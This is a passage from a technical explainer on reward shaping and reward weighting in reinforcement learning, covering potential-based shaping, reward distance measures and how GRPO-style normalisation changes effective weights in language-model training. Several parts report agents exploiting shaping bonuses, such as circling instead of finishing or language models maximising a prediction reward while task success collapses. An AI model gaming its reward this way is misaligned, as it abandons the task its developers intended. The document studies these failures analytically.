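One of these changes is redistributing reward over next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and earns 0 in A and 6 in B. Changing these rewards to 2 and 4 leaves the average at 3, so it affects no policy's expected return. This equivalence depends on the dynamics staying fixed. If the probabilities later shift to 90% for A and 10% for B, the original rewards average 0.6 and the new ones 2.2. Under fixed dynamics, changing the reward for a step that can never happen also leaves every policy's expected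 return the same.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem by Skalse and Abate. For finite tasks with discounting, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of multiplication by a positive number, potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states.

Preserving only the optimal policies is easier, because the inferior ones may change places. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is a function Ψ, with one value for each state, such that

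E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ is then the best attainable return from each state under the new reward. Each optimal action attains it and every other action falls short, by an amount that the designer is free to choose.

The earlier bonus of 0.2 for the treasure worth 86 was not potential-based, but it still left the optimal route unchanged at weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Similarly, if a finite task has one best policy and a clear runner-up, adding any bounded term leaves the best policy unchanged when β is small enough. If several policies tie for best, even a tiny β may break the tie, but the policy that wins will be one of those that tied.

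The ranking of inferior policies matters when the agent might later need one of them. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable after training, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

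Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading, because doubling every reward produces large differences without changing any decision. Several distance measures therefore remove changes that don't affect decisions before comparing the functions.

Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two rewards. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form. To the reward for a step from s to s′, it adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, then subtracts a constant and the average reward for leaving s. The averages are over actions and next states drawn from distributions that the user chooses. This conversion removes potential-based shaping. A potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for arriving in s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) from every reward for leaving it, and these two effects cancel when the standard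 form discounts the second and adds it to the first. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect positive correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation.

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), published in 2022, averages over next states drawn from the environment's real transition probabilities instead of an arbitrary distribution. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of measures that also remove redistribution over next states. One version uses the expected returns of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. It takes each reward, adds the discounted expected return from the next state, subtracts the expected return from the current state, and averages the result over the possible next states. It then scales both results to the same size and measures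 the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

We can work this out by hand for an endless task with one state and three actions. The table compares four rewards, using Euclidean distance and a fixed policy that chooses actions at random. Exactly opposite rewards would be 2 apart.

| Reward for actions A, B and C | Best action | STARC distance from the first row |
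|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | A | 0 |
| 11, 9, 3 | A | 0 |
| 5, 1, 4 | A | 1.44 |
| 5, 5.1, 1 | B | 0.26 |

The second reward is twice the first plus 1, so its STARC distance from the first is zero. The third swaps the values of the two inferior actions, which puts it far from the first but leaves A as the best action. The fourth is much closer to the first, but its best action is B. A non-zero STARC distance shows that two rewards rank some pair of policies differently, but they may still have the same optimal policy. Rewards with the same optimal policy can even be farther apart than rewards with different ones.

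The STARC distance between two rewards limits how much reward a policy change can lose under the first if the new policy scores at least as well under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies' scores under the first reward, is at most a constant times the distance. They also proved that whenever the distance is above zero, some such change loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. This lower bound applies to the worst such change, so an agent that switches from one reward's optimal policy to the other's may lose nothing.

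EPIC gives an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of another, but no lower limit. Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure can guarantee a lower limit in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good, so optimizing the wrong reward loses nothing. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution also rank all policies identically, yet the EPIC distance between them can be above zero.

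Skalse and colleagues tested how well the measures predict losses in practice by comparing 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure that used the same type of norm. Switching EPIC's standardised rewards to a norm based on the largest single difference cut the correlation to 0.052.

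Estimation error is another reason for caution. In a simulated robot-arm task called Reacher, the researchers compared the true reward with a version that added random potential-based shaping. The real distance between them is 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, which is enough for choosing among candidates, but someone who used them to decide whether an added term was harmless would have wrongly rejected the shaping term.

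### Making a bonus safe

Any bonus that depends only on the state can serve as a potential. For the football-playing agent, the potential could be 1 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. The agent would then gain about 1 on touching the ball and lose 1 on letting go, so repeated touching would no longer increase its total reward.

A novelty bonus also depends on where the agent has been, so converting it to potential-based shaping requires a potential that depends on that history. The 2024 paper *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* addresses complex bonuses of this kind.

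One construction preserves optimality, the aim stated in the subtitle of *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), by cancelling the bonuses at the end of the run. The potential is the sum of all bonuses so far, with each bonus growing every step at a rate set by the discount factor. On the last step, this potential is subtracted from the agent's reward.

With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps, the amount still to be subtracted is 1.11 after the first step and 2.35 after the second. If the run ends on the third step, the agent gets −2.35 on that step. The discounted total of these added rewards is 1 + 0.9 − 1.9 = 0, so the bonuses can guide exploration early in the run without changing the value of any policy.

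The final penalty that cancels the bonuses grows quickly with episode length, because each bonus must be divided by γ once for every step between it and the end. At γ = 0.99, a hundred bonuses of 1, one per step, require a final penalty of 173, and a thousand require about 2.3 million. A neural network would struggle to learn from such a reward, and an inexperienced agent might learn to avoid finishing. The method also fails in tasks that never end, because the agent never receives the penalty.

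Another approach lets the correction depend on the action. As the condition with Ψ shows, a bonus may raise or lower the values of inferior actions as long as they stay inferior, but during training the agent can only estimate which actions are inferior. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method called ADOPS and proves that it preserves the optimal policy under fewer assumptions than earlier methods. The paper also reports the best performance so far in one difficult environment. The comparison was with other methods that preserve the optimal policy, so it does not show whether ADOPS learns faster than an ordinary bonus with a well-chosen β.

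The simplest remedy is to reduce β to zero during training, although the optimal policy can become right before β reaches zero. In the cyclist's case, riding to the goal is optimal for any β below 0.05. If β starts at 0.8 and halves every thousand runs, it drops below that breakpoint after five thousand. By then the agent has spent thousands of runs learning to circle, and it needs enough time and exploration to learn something else. In experiments by Behboudian and colleagues, where advice changed how the agent chose actions but not the reward, the best fading speed depended on whether the advice was good. Choosing a fading speed for β is also difficult, since the breakpoint is usually unknown.

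None of these remedies guarantees good learning, and neither does a term that is potential-based from the start. *RECREG* (2026) tested two kinds of potential-based shaping in a small grid world, with agents that must obey safety rules. With the study's own model-free method, the first kind made learning slightly unstable and the agent settled on an inferior policy, while the second made learning more stable and led to the optimum. With another learning method, the first kind led the agent to the safest possible policy, which earned no task reward, while the second improved both safety and task performance.

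### A running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, also compares a direct bonus with its potential-based version, but on a much larger problem. They trained a policy to make a simulated humanoid robot run by controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward had positive terms for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalties for high torques, jerky movements and falls.

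The researchers added three hints to the baseline reward: keep the torso upright, keep the body about 0.60 metres above the ground, and keep the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards. In the direct version, the robot earned a reward at every step for how well it followed each hint. In the potential-based version, it earned a reward only for improving and lost reward for getting worse. They tuned the weights of both versions, trained ten agents with each and another ten without hints, and compared them on the baseline reward.

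All three groups reached similar scores, though the agents with potential-based hints did slightly better and learned slightly faster. The groups differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance between the ten runs of 0.946 for potential-based hints, 1.905 for direct hints and 2.025 without hints.

Agents with direct hints scored slightly below those without hints, as expected if they were giving up some baseline reward for a second objective. Their average body height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, compared with 0.639 for the potential-based group. But the baseline score does not fully reflect what the hints improved. Agents without hints ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of hint corrected the gait.

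The researchers then varied the weight of one hint at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance with potential-based hints changed little. Raising the weight of a directly added hint made the agents follow that hint but run worse. The upright-torso hint did the most damage, because a running body sways and leans into turns.

These results fit the theory, but the potential-based version did not quite meet its conditions. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct discount factor in the shaping term, so they used γ = 1 there while the agent learned with γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. As with any undiscounted change in potential, the mismatch adds a direct reward of (1 − γ)Φ on every step, where γ is the agent's discount factor.

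This leftover was small. Each potential-based hint had a published weight of 1, so it contained a direct reward with a weight of 0.01. The direct versions had published weights of 5 for the torso, 2 for height and 1 for the legs. Even at ten times the tuned value, the leftover's weight was only 0.1, while the direct torso hint's was 50, five times the weight on matching the commanded speed. The potential-based hints were therefore still a second objective, but their leftover weight was so small that changing their scale a hundredfold hardly mattered.

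### What people call shaping

Researchers disagree about what counts as shaping. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey limits the term to methods that add something to the task reward. It excludes replacing the reward with a learned one, redistributing it over time, and changing the agent's policy directly. By this definition, a novelty bonus is shaping whether or not it is potential-based. Murphy likewise calls any added reward term F a shaping function and warns that in general it can change the optimal policy. Jeon and colleagues use "direct reward shaping" for terms that reward the current state on every step, which others would call extra objectives.

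The name is therefore a poor guide to whether a term can change the optimal policy, and the formula doesn't show which terms are objectives. In the robot's reward, the torque penalty and the direct height hint were both weighted terms in one sum, but Jeon and colleagues counted the torque penalty as part of the baseline and the height hint as shaping. The two terms differed in the evaluation, where a robot scored higher for saving torque but not for keeping to a height of 0.60 metres.

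In Bahrpeyma's description of shaping, the agent trains on R + F but is judged by R alone. A designer who adds an energy penalty has to decide whether a slower run that uses less energy could be better. If it could, energy belongs in the evaluation criterion, and its weight β should reflect how much speed the designer would give up to save energy. If it could not, the penalty is only there to guide learning, and any policy that sacrifices speed to save energy is a mistake.

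## What do reward weights do in language-model training?

Developers who limit the length of a language model's answers have to decide how much of the main goal they would give up for brevity, just as they do when they penalise a robot's energy use. They usually set this trade-off with a weighted sum of rewards. For example, they might give an answer 1 point for being correct, 1 for following the required format, 1 for staying under a length limit, and a further score for safety. Common training algorithms then rescale the rewards before using them, and some kinds of rescaling change the weights.

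### From a sum of rewards to a training signal

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Most rewards arrive when the answer is finished, so an answer's return is usually its total score.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace the main algorithms back to one objective, the expected reward. Training samples some answers, makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The size of each change depends on the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds what the model typically earns on that prompt. Older methods train a second network to estimate the typical reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and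 compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ, and dividing by it can give different reward totals the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a sum of two yes/no rewards in a group of two answers. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are the same.

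*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Many weight changes therefore have no effect. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity has a weight w between 0 and 1, the possible totals, from lowest to highest, are 0 for a long wrong answer, w for a short wrong one, 1 for a long correct one and 1 + w for a short correct one. This order is the same for every such w, so a group of two produces the same advantages at w = 0.1 as at w = 0.9.

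In a large group, the sizes of the differences matter again. The division scales all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, so their relative weights stay the same, but some prompts count more than others. For a single yes/no reward with success rate p, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with large groups maximises a multiple of arcsin √p instead of p. This function increases with p, so the best policy for any one prompt stays the same. But the same network answers every prompt, and if doing better on one means doing worse on another, the rescaling can change which policy is best overall.

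### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues published GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, in January 2026. It normalises each reward within the group first, then applies the weights and adds the results:

advantage = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …,

where A₁ is the normalised advantage for the first reward alone. A final step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, which leaves the relative weights as they were. In the two-answer example, an answer that earns both rewards now gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, twice as much as an answer that earns one.

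In the paper's three-answer example, the two rewards are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every answer has a total of 1, so the model learns nothing under GRPO. With equal weights, it also learns nothing under GDPO, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to keep a signal here.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the paper's experiments. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

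*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), however, found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a noisy learned model. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, their rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies the noise. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

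### Effective weights

Separate normalisation changes the weights in a way we can calculate. A yes/no reward with success rate p has a mean of p and a variance of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In a large group, the measured standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average direction of training, but dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward's weight by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A nominal weight w therefore acts as

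w / √(p(1 − p)).

This is 2w at p = 0.5 and about 10w at p = 0.99. If half of a model's answers are correct and 99% are short, equal nominal weights make brevity count five times as much as correctness. GRPO applied to the sum would weight the two equally.

Real groups are small, so every answer in a group can be short, and such a group provides no training signal about brevity. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact average update for a finite group. The last column of this table comes from that formula.

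| Success rate | Effective weight, large group | Effective weight, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0w | 1.9w |
| 0.9 | 3.3w | 2.8w |
| 0.95 | 4.6w | 3.3w |
| 0.99 | 10.1w | 3.7w |

With 16 answers, the effective weight levels off near 3.9w as p approaches 1, because unanimous groups become common. A brevity reward earned 99% of the time then counts about twice as much as a correctness reward earned 50% of the time, rather than five times as much. The table is symmetrical, so a reward that the model earns 1% of the time is scaled up by the same factor as one that it earns 99% of the time.

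Two algorithms with the same nominal weights may therefore optimise different objectives. Suppose that, on one prompt, policy A gives correct answers 80% of the time and short ones 90% of the time, while policy B gives correct answers 65% of the time and short ones 99% of the time. With equal weights, the plain sum is higher for A (1.70 versus 1.64). In the large-group approximation, separate normalisation instead maximises the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the two rewards, where p is the success rate, and this sum is higher for B (4.82 versus 4.71).

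The effective weights also change during training, while the nominal ones stay fixed. For example, a length reward that the model quickly learns to satisfy gains influence as its success rate rises from 50% towards 100%, which is probably the opposite of what the designer wants.

### Cutting the weight on length

Liu and colleagues tested how reward weights affect DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on competition mathematics with groups of 16 answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, and any answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned points equal to the length weight. They tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then repeated the experiment with a conditioned reward, which gives the length points only when the answer is also correct. The table gives GDPO's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

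| Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward | Over-long answers, plain reward | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Over-long answers, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before this training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over-long. With the plain reward, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of over-long answers, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. The pattern was the same with GRPO, where the share was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% as the weight fell.

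Liu and colleagues' explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns it first whatever its weight. Breakpoints are another possible explanation. Suppose the model solves a certain problem 60% of the time with a long answer and 20% of the time with a short one. If the weight on brevity is w, a long answer earns 0.6 on average and a short one earns 0.2 + w, so the long answer is better only if w is below 0.4. For this problem, the optimal policy is to give the short answer at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the long answer at 0.25. At a weight of 1, a long answer can't earn more than a short one on any problem, even if it raises the success rate from 0 to 100%.

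These breakpoints are for the plain sum, and GDPO's rescaling would move them. Learning must also have some effect on the results, because under GDPO the share of over-long responses fell when the weight on brevity dropped from 0.75 to 0.5, and lowering that weight can't make an optimal policy briefer.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The conditioned reward gave GDPO 4.6 points more accuracy on AIME at a length weight of 1, but the over-long share rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It is tempting to describe this as fixing the training while keeping the goal. In fact the goal changed too:

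| Answer | Plain reward, length weight 1 | Conditioned reward, length weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

A short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one under the plain reward, but not under the conditioned reward. For the problem that the model solves 60% of the time at length and 20% of the time briefly, the conditioned reward averages 0.6 for the long answer and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the short one. The optimal policy therefore switches to the long answer, although the length weight is still 1. An agent that optimizes the conditioned reward well should be more accurate and give more over-long answers.

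The trade was milder on easier problems. On MATH, another benchmark, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the over-long share rose from 0.1% to 1.4%.

Liu and colleagues argue that weights work more predictably once the reward is conditioned, because the share of over-long responses rises steadily as the length weight falls. On AIME, the share did rise steadily under GRPO, from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% over three cuts to the weight. Under GDPO, however, it rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first cut and by less than a point over the next two.

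### Weights that change during training

If one reward is easy to learn and another is hard, a designer may want to shift weight to the hard one once the model has learned the easy one. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically. In each batch, it divides every reward's standard deviation by its mean and sets the weights in proportion to the results, so a reward that has become nearly uniform gets little weight.

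Their motivation is that normalising each reward separately can amplify noise. Once nearly all answers earn close to the maximum on some reward, the remaining differences are mostly chance, but separate normalisation scales them up to about the size of real differences. In one of their four-answer examples, fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real improvement on the other reward, and the wrong answer ranks highest.

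For a yes/no reward, the standard deviation divided by the mean is √((1 − p)/p). Suppose all prompts have the same success rate and the groups are large. Combining this factor with GDPO's then gives

√((1 − p)/p) × 1/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/p.

Nearly perfect rewards no longer get a boost, because the factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.01 at p = 0.99. Weighting each reward by 1/p amounts to maximising the product of the success rates. This product is 0.72 for policy A from the earlier example and 0.64 for policy B, so A is better again. SAW therefore changes the objective as well as the course of learning.

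The measured gains were small. On a tool-calling benchmark, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 35.6% to 36.6% for one with 3 billion. Adding SAW to GRPO raised accuracy by 1.0 and 0.1 percentage points, respectively.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, tried two methods on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The first multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher after a training step that enlarged the hypervolume. Because this factor scales all three rewards equally, it can change the size of the training steps but not the trade-off between the rewards. In standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Yet Lu, Wang and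 colleagues report that, with GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. If the software used the standard division, these differences must have another cause, such as chance. With balanced weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825.

The second method does change the relative weights. It estimates which objective currently contributes most to overall improvement from the gradients, the directions in which each reward pushes the network's parameters. The researchers report that, with Qwen3-8B, its Pareto fronts dominated those from three fixed sets of weights. They argue that fixed weights miss dents in the front. Randomising between policies can fill such dents, so any that remain must come from the limits of the network.

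### When improving one objective harms another

During training, some objectives may improve while others get worse, even if a policy exists that does well on all of them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when this happens. For a small training step, the change in an objective is proportional to the covariance between its reward and the weighted score over the model's current answers. An objective improves if answers with high weighted scores also tend to have high rewards on that objective.

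Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 50% are short and 2% are both. The variance of correctness is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and its covariance with brevity is 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.08. With a weight of 1 on correctness and w on brevity, the covariance between correctness and the weighted score is

0.16 − 0.08w.

Accuracy improves if w is below 2 and gets worse above 2. This threshold depends on what the model currently writes and would move if the model learned to give more answers that are both short and correct. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that accuracy and brevity conflict at the optimum.

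Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives, from fixed weights to methods that adjust the gradients. With the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine made answers more concise and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the same training procedure, only fixed weights caused interference.

The paper's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight only when its covariance falls below a target. On a set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with fixed weights. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.101 with COVER and by 0.149 with fixed weights. On an easier set, where all objectives were already improving together, COVER finished at most 0.02 below fixed weights on any objective.

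### The penalty for departing from the starting model

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version, so that it keeps its general abilities and doesn't exploit flaws in the reward. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the usual objective:

expected reward − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty is one more weighted term, with β as its weight, but it depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the total is no longer a linear function of those probabilities. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

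starting probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of giving an answer worth 0 and a 10% chance of giving one worth 1. The optimal probability of the better answer is 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. Every change in β changes the optimal policy here, so there are no breakpoints like those in the submarine example, where the best route stayed the same over a range of weights.

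Doubling all the other weights now matters too, because it has the same effect as halving β. Normalisation in GRPO has a similar effect, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation and the penalty is usually added separately. Rewards with a small spread therefore gain weight relative to the penalty. For a yes/no reward in a large group, the penalty's effective weight is 0.5β at a success rate of 50% and 0.1β at 99%. A published coefficient, such as the 0.0005 in GDPO's mathematics runs, therefore isn't enough to tell how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

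Potential-based shaping still does not change the optimal policy when this penalty is used, because it subtracts the same number from the reward of every answer to a prompt, and that number cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

The formula for the optimal policy suggests a way to choose the weights after training. A designer trains a separate policy for each reward, all with the same starting model and penalty. Raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its reward's weight, then multiplying the results, gives the optimal policy for the weighted sum.

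Suppose a policy trained for helpfulness gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while one trained for safety gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With exponents of 0.5 each, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.37, which become probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 when scaled to sum to 1. Raising the safety exponent to 0.75 and lowering the helpfulness exponent to 0.25 changes these to 0.43 and 0.57, with no further training.

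*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method called PRISM. It uses one shared network with a different learned prefix for each reward, plus a "negative" policy that learns answers that fail on any reward. As the model chooses each token, the method adds the weighted policies and subtracts the negative one. The theory is exact only for whole answers. Rescaling the probabilities after every token is an approximation because it leaves out the probabilities the policies would assign to possible continuations.

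Liang and colleagues score each method on two sets of science questions by averaging the percentages of answers that are correct, correctly formatted, and both. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7, and GDPO, the best of the other methods, scored 45.0. Much of the gain came from formatting. On the harder question set, 81% of answers were correctly formatted with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% and 28%.

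With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the paper reports a lead of 8.0 points for PRISM, but one of PRISM's averages doesn't match its components. Averaging those components the way the paper does for the other methods reduces the lead to 2.6 points. With the 3-billion-parameter version, PRISM's lead over GRPO on the summed reward was 0.6 points.

### Potential-based rewards for each step

Several papers from 2026 apply the theorem of Ng and colleagues to language models that work through a task in steps, with the usual condition that the final potential is zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves invariance for a policy that controls the software around a fixed language model. Its experiments set all potentials to zero, so they don't test whether shaping helps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the result for potentials that depend on the whole history of an interaction.

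In other work, such as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the model supplies the potential for a different agent. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also proposes this, but its pilot experiment ran without shaping.

Correct potential-based shaping has no effect on GRPO training if the algorithm uses only each answer's total reward. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(prompt), to each total, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean.

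Shaping rewards affect training only if they are applied step by step. One valid way to do this is to credit each token with all the reward that comes after it. Shaping then subtracts the potential of the current text from that credit. Because this text is already fixed when the model chooses the next token, the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, though normalising the steps afterwards may undo this guarantee. A good potential can also reduce the noise.

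*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that adding a bonus for good reasoning in GRPO leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potential used for the bonus is zero at the question and equals a learned quality score at the finished answer. The step rewards therefore add up to that score, which differs between answers, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply. Two correct answers with quality scores of 0.3 and 0.8 would no longer earn the same total reward. Whether a wrong answer could earn more than a correct one depends on the size of the bonus.

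*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards a model for the correct steps of a mathematical proof, which the program Lean can check. The ideal potential would reflect the true value of each partial proof, but the researchers don't know that value. They therefore use potential-based shaping as a guide to what good step rewards look like and claim no guarantee.

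*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that a reward that only resembles shaping can go badly wrong. Wang trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with 10 points for success. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the improvement in its prediction score. Over a whole run these extra rewards can add up to at most 0.1, only 1% of the reward for success.

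All eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the models' predictions became almost perfect and their success rate fell to about zero. The theorem's guarantee did not apply, because the potential scored the model's own predictions and so changed with the policy. The algorithm also credited each step only with its own reward, so a step that raised the prediction score was not penalised when the score later fell.

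Normalisation then made the small reward dominant. When every attempt in a group fails, the prediction rewards may be almost the only thing that differs. If four attempts have prediction totals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, multiplying them by 0.1 or by 0.01 gives the same advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and training collapsed with all three. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned success to the level of training without the prediction reward, but no version of the reward measurably improved on that level.

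## What explains a change in performance after the weights are changed?

Wang could see that training had collapsed because success meant the same thing under every reward: the model either completed the household task or it didn't. A designer who changes the weights and then compares training scores has no such fixed measure. Suppose a submarine always takes the fourteen-step route to the treasure worth 116. With weights of 0.75 on time and 0.25 on treasure, it scores 18.5. With weights of 0.5 each, it scores

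0.5 × 116 − 0.5 × 14 = 51.

The score has nearly tripled, but the submarine still takes the same fourteen-step route. That route was optimal under the old weights. Under the new ones, it scores 1.5 points less than the best routes, which take seventeen and nineteen steps and both score 52.5.

The value vector (−14, 116) doesn't have this problem because it is the same whatever weights the designer applies to it. But when neither of two policies dominates the other, the designer still needs a fixed evaluation criterion to choose between them.

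### Objective effect and learning effect

Even on a fixed criterion, a score can change for two reasons. New weights may make a different policy optimal, and they may also change how close the agent gets to the optimal policy. For each set of training weights, let V be the criterion score of the optimal policy for those weights and L the criterion score of the policy the agent learned. The learning gap, measured here by the criterion instead of the training reward, is G = V − L. With 1 for the old weights and 2 for the new ones, the observed change is

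L₂ − L₁ = (V₂ − V₁) − (G₂ − G₁).

The first bracket is the objective effect, the amount a perfect learner would gain or lose from the change. The remaining term, −(G₂ − G₁), is the learning effect, which is positive when the gap shrinks.

For example, suppose the criterion is the weighted sum with weights (0.7, 0.3), where the time weight comes first. One agent trains with weights (0.9, 0.1) and learns the five-step route, and another trains with (0.75, 0.25) and learns the nine-step route.

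| Criterion score | Trained at (0.9, 0.1) | Trained at (0.75, 0.25) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the training weights | 18.5 | 25.0 | +6.5 |
| Learned policy | 13.9 | 21.3 | +7.4 |
| Learning gap | 4.6 | 3.7 | −0.9 |

The new objective accounts for 6.5 of the 7.4 points gained, and better learning accounts for the other 0.9. The two effects can also work against each other. Suppose an agent learns perfectly at (0.9, 0.1) and scores 18.5, and the designer then trains another on the criterion itself. If the new agent gets stuck on the three-step route, it scores 8.1. The objective effect is still +6.5, but the gap has grown by 16.9, so the score falls by 10.4. The designer might wrongly conclude that the new weights were a mistake.

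A learning gap can be negative when measured by the criterion. An agent that trains with weights (0.9, 0.1) but settles on the eight-step route falls 0.1 short of the optimum on its training reward. It scores 20.2 on the criterion, 1.7 more than it would have scored with the optimal policy for that reward.

When routes tie for the optimum, the objective effect is partly undetermined. At equal weights, the two best routes both score 52.5, but they score 24.7 and 23.9 on the criterion. The objective effect of moving to equal weights can therefore differ by up to 0.8 points, depending on which route is treated as the optimum.

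### When nobody knows the optimal policy

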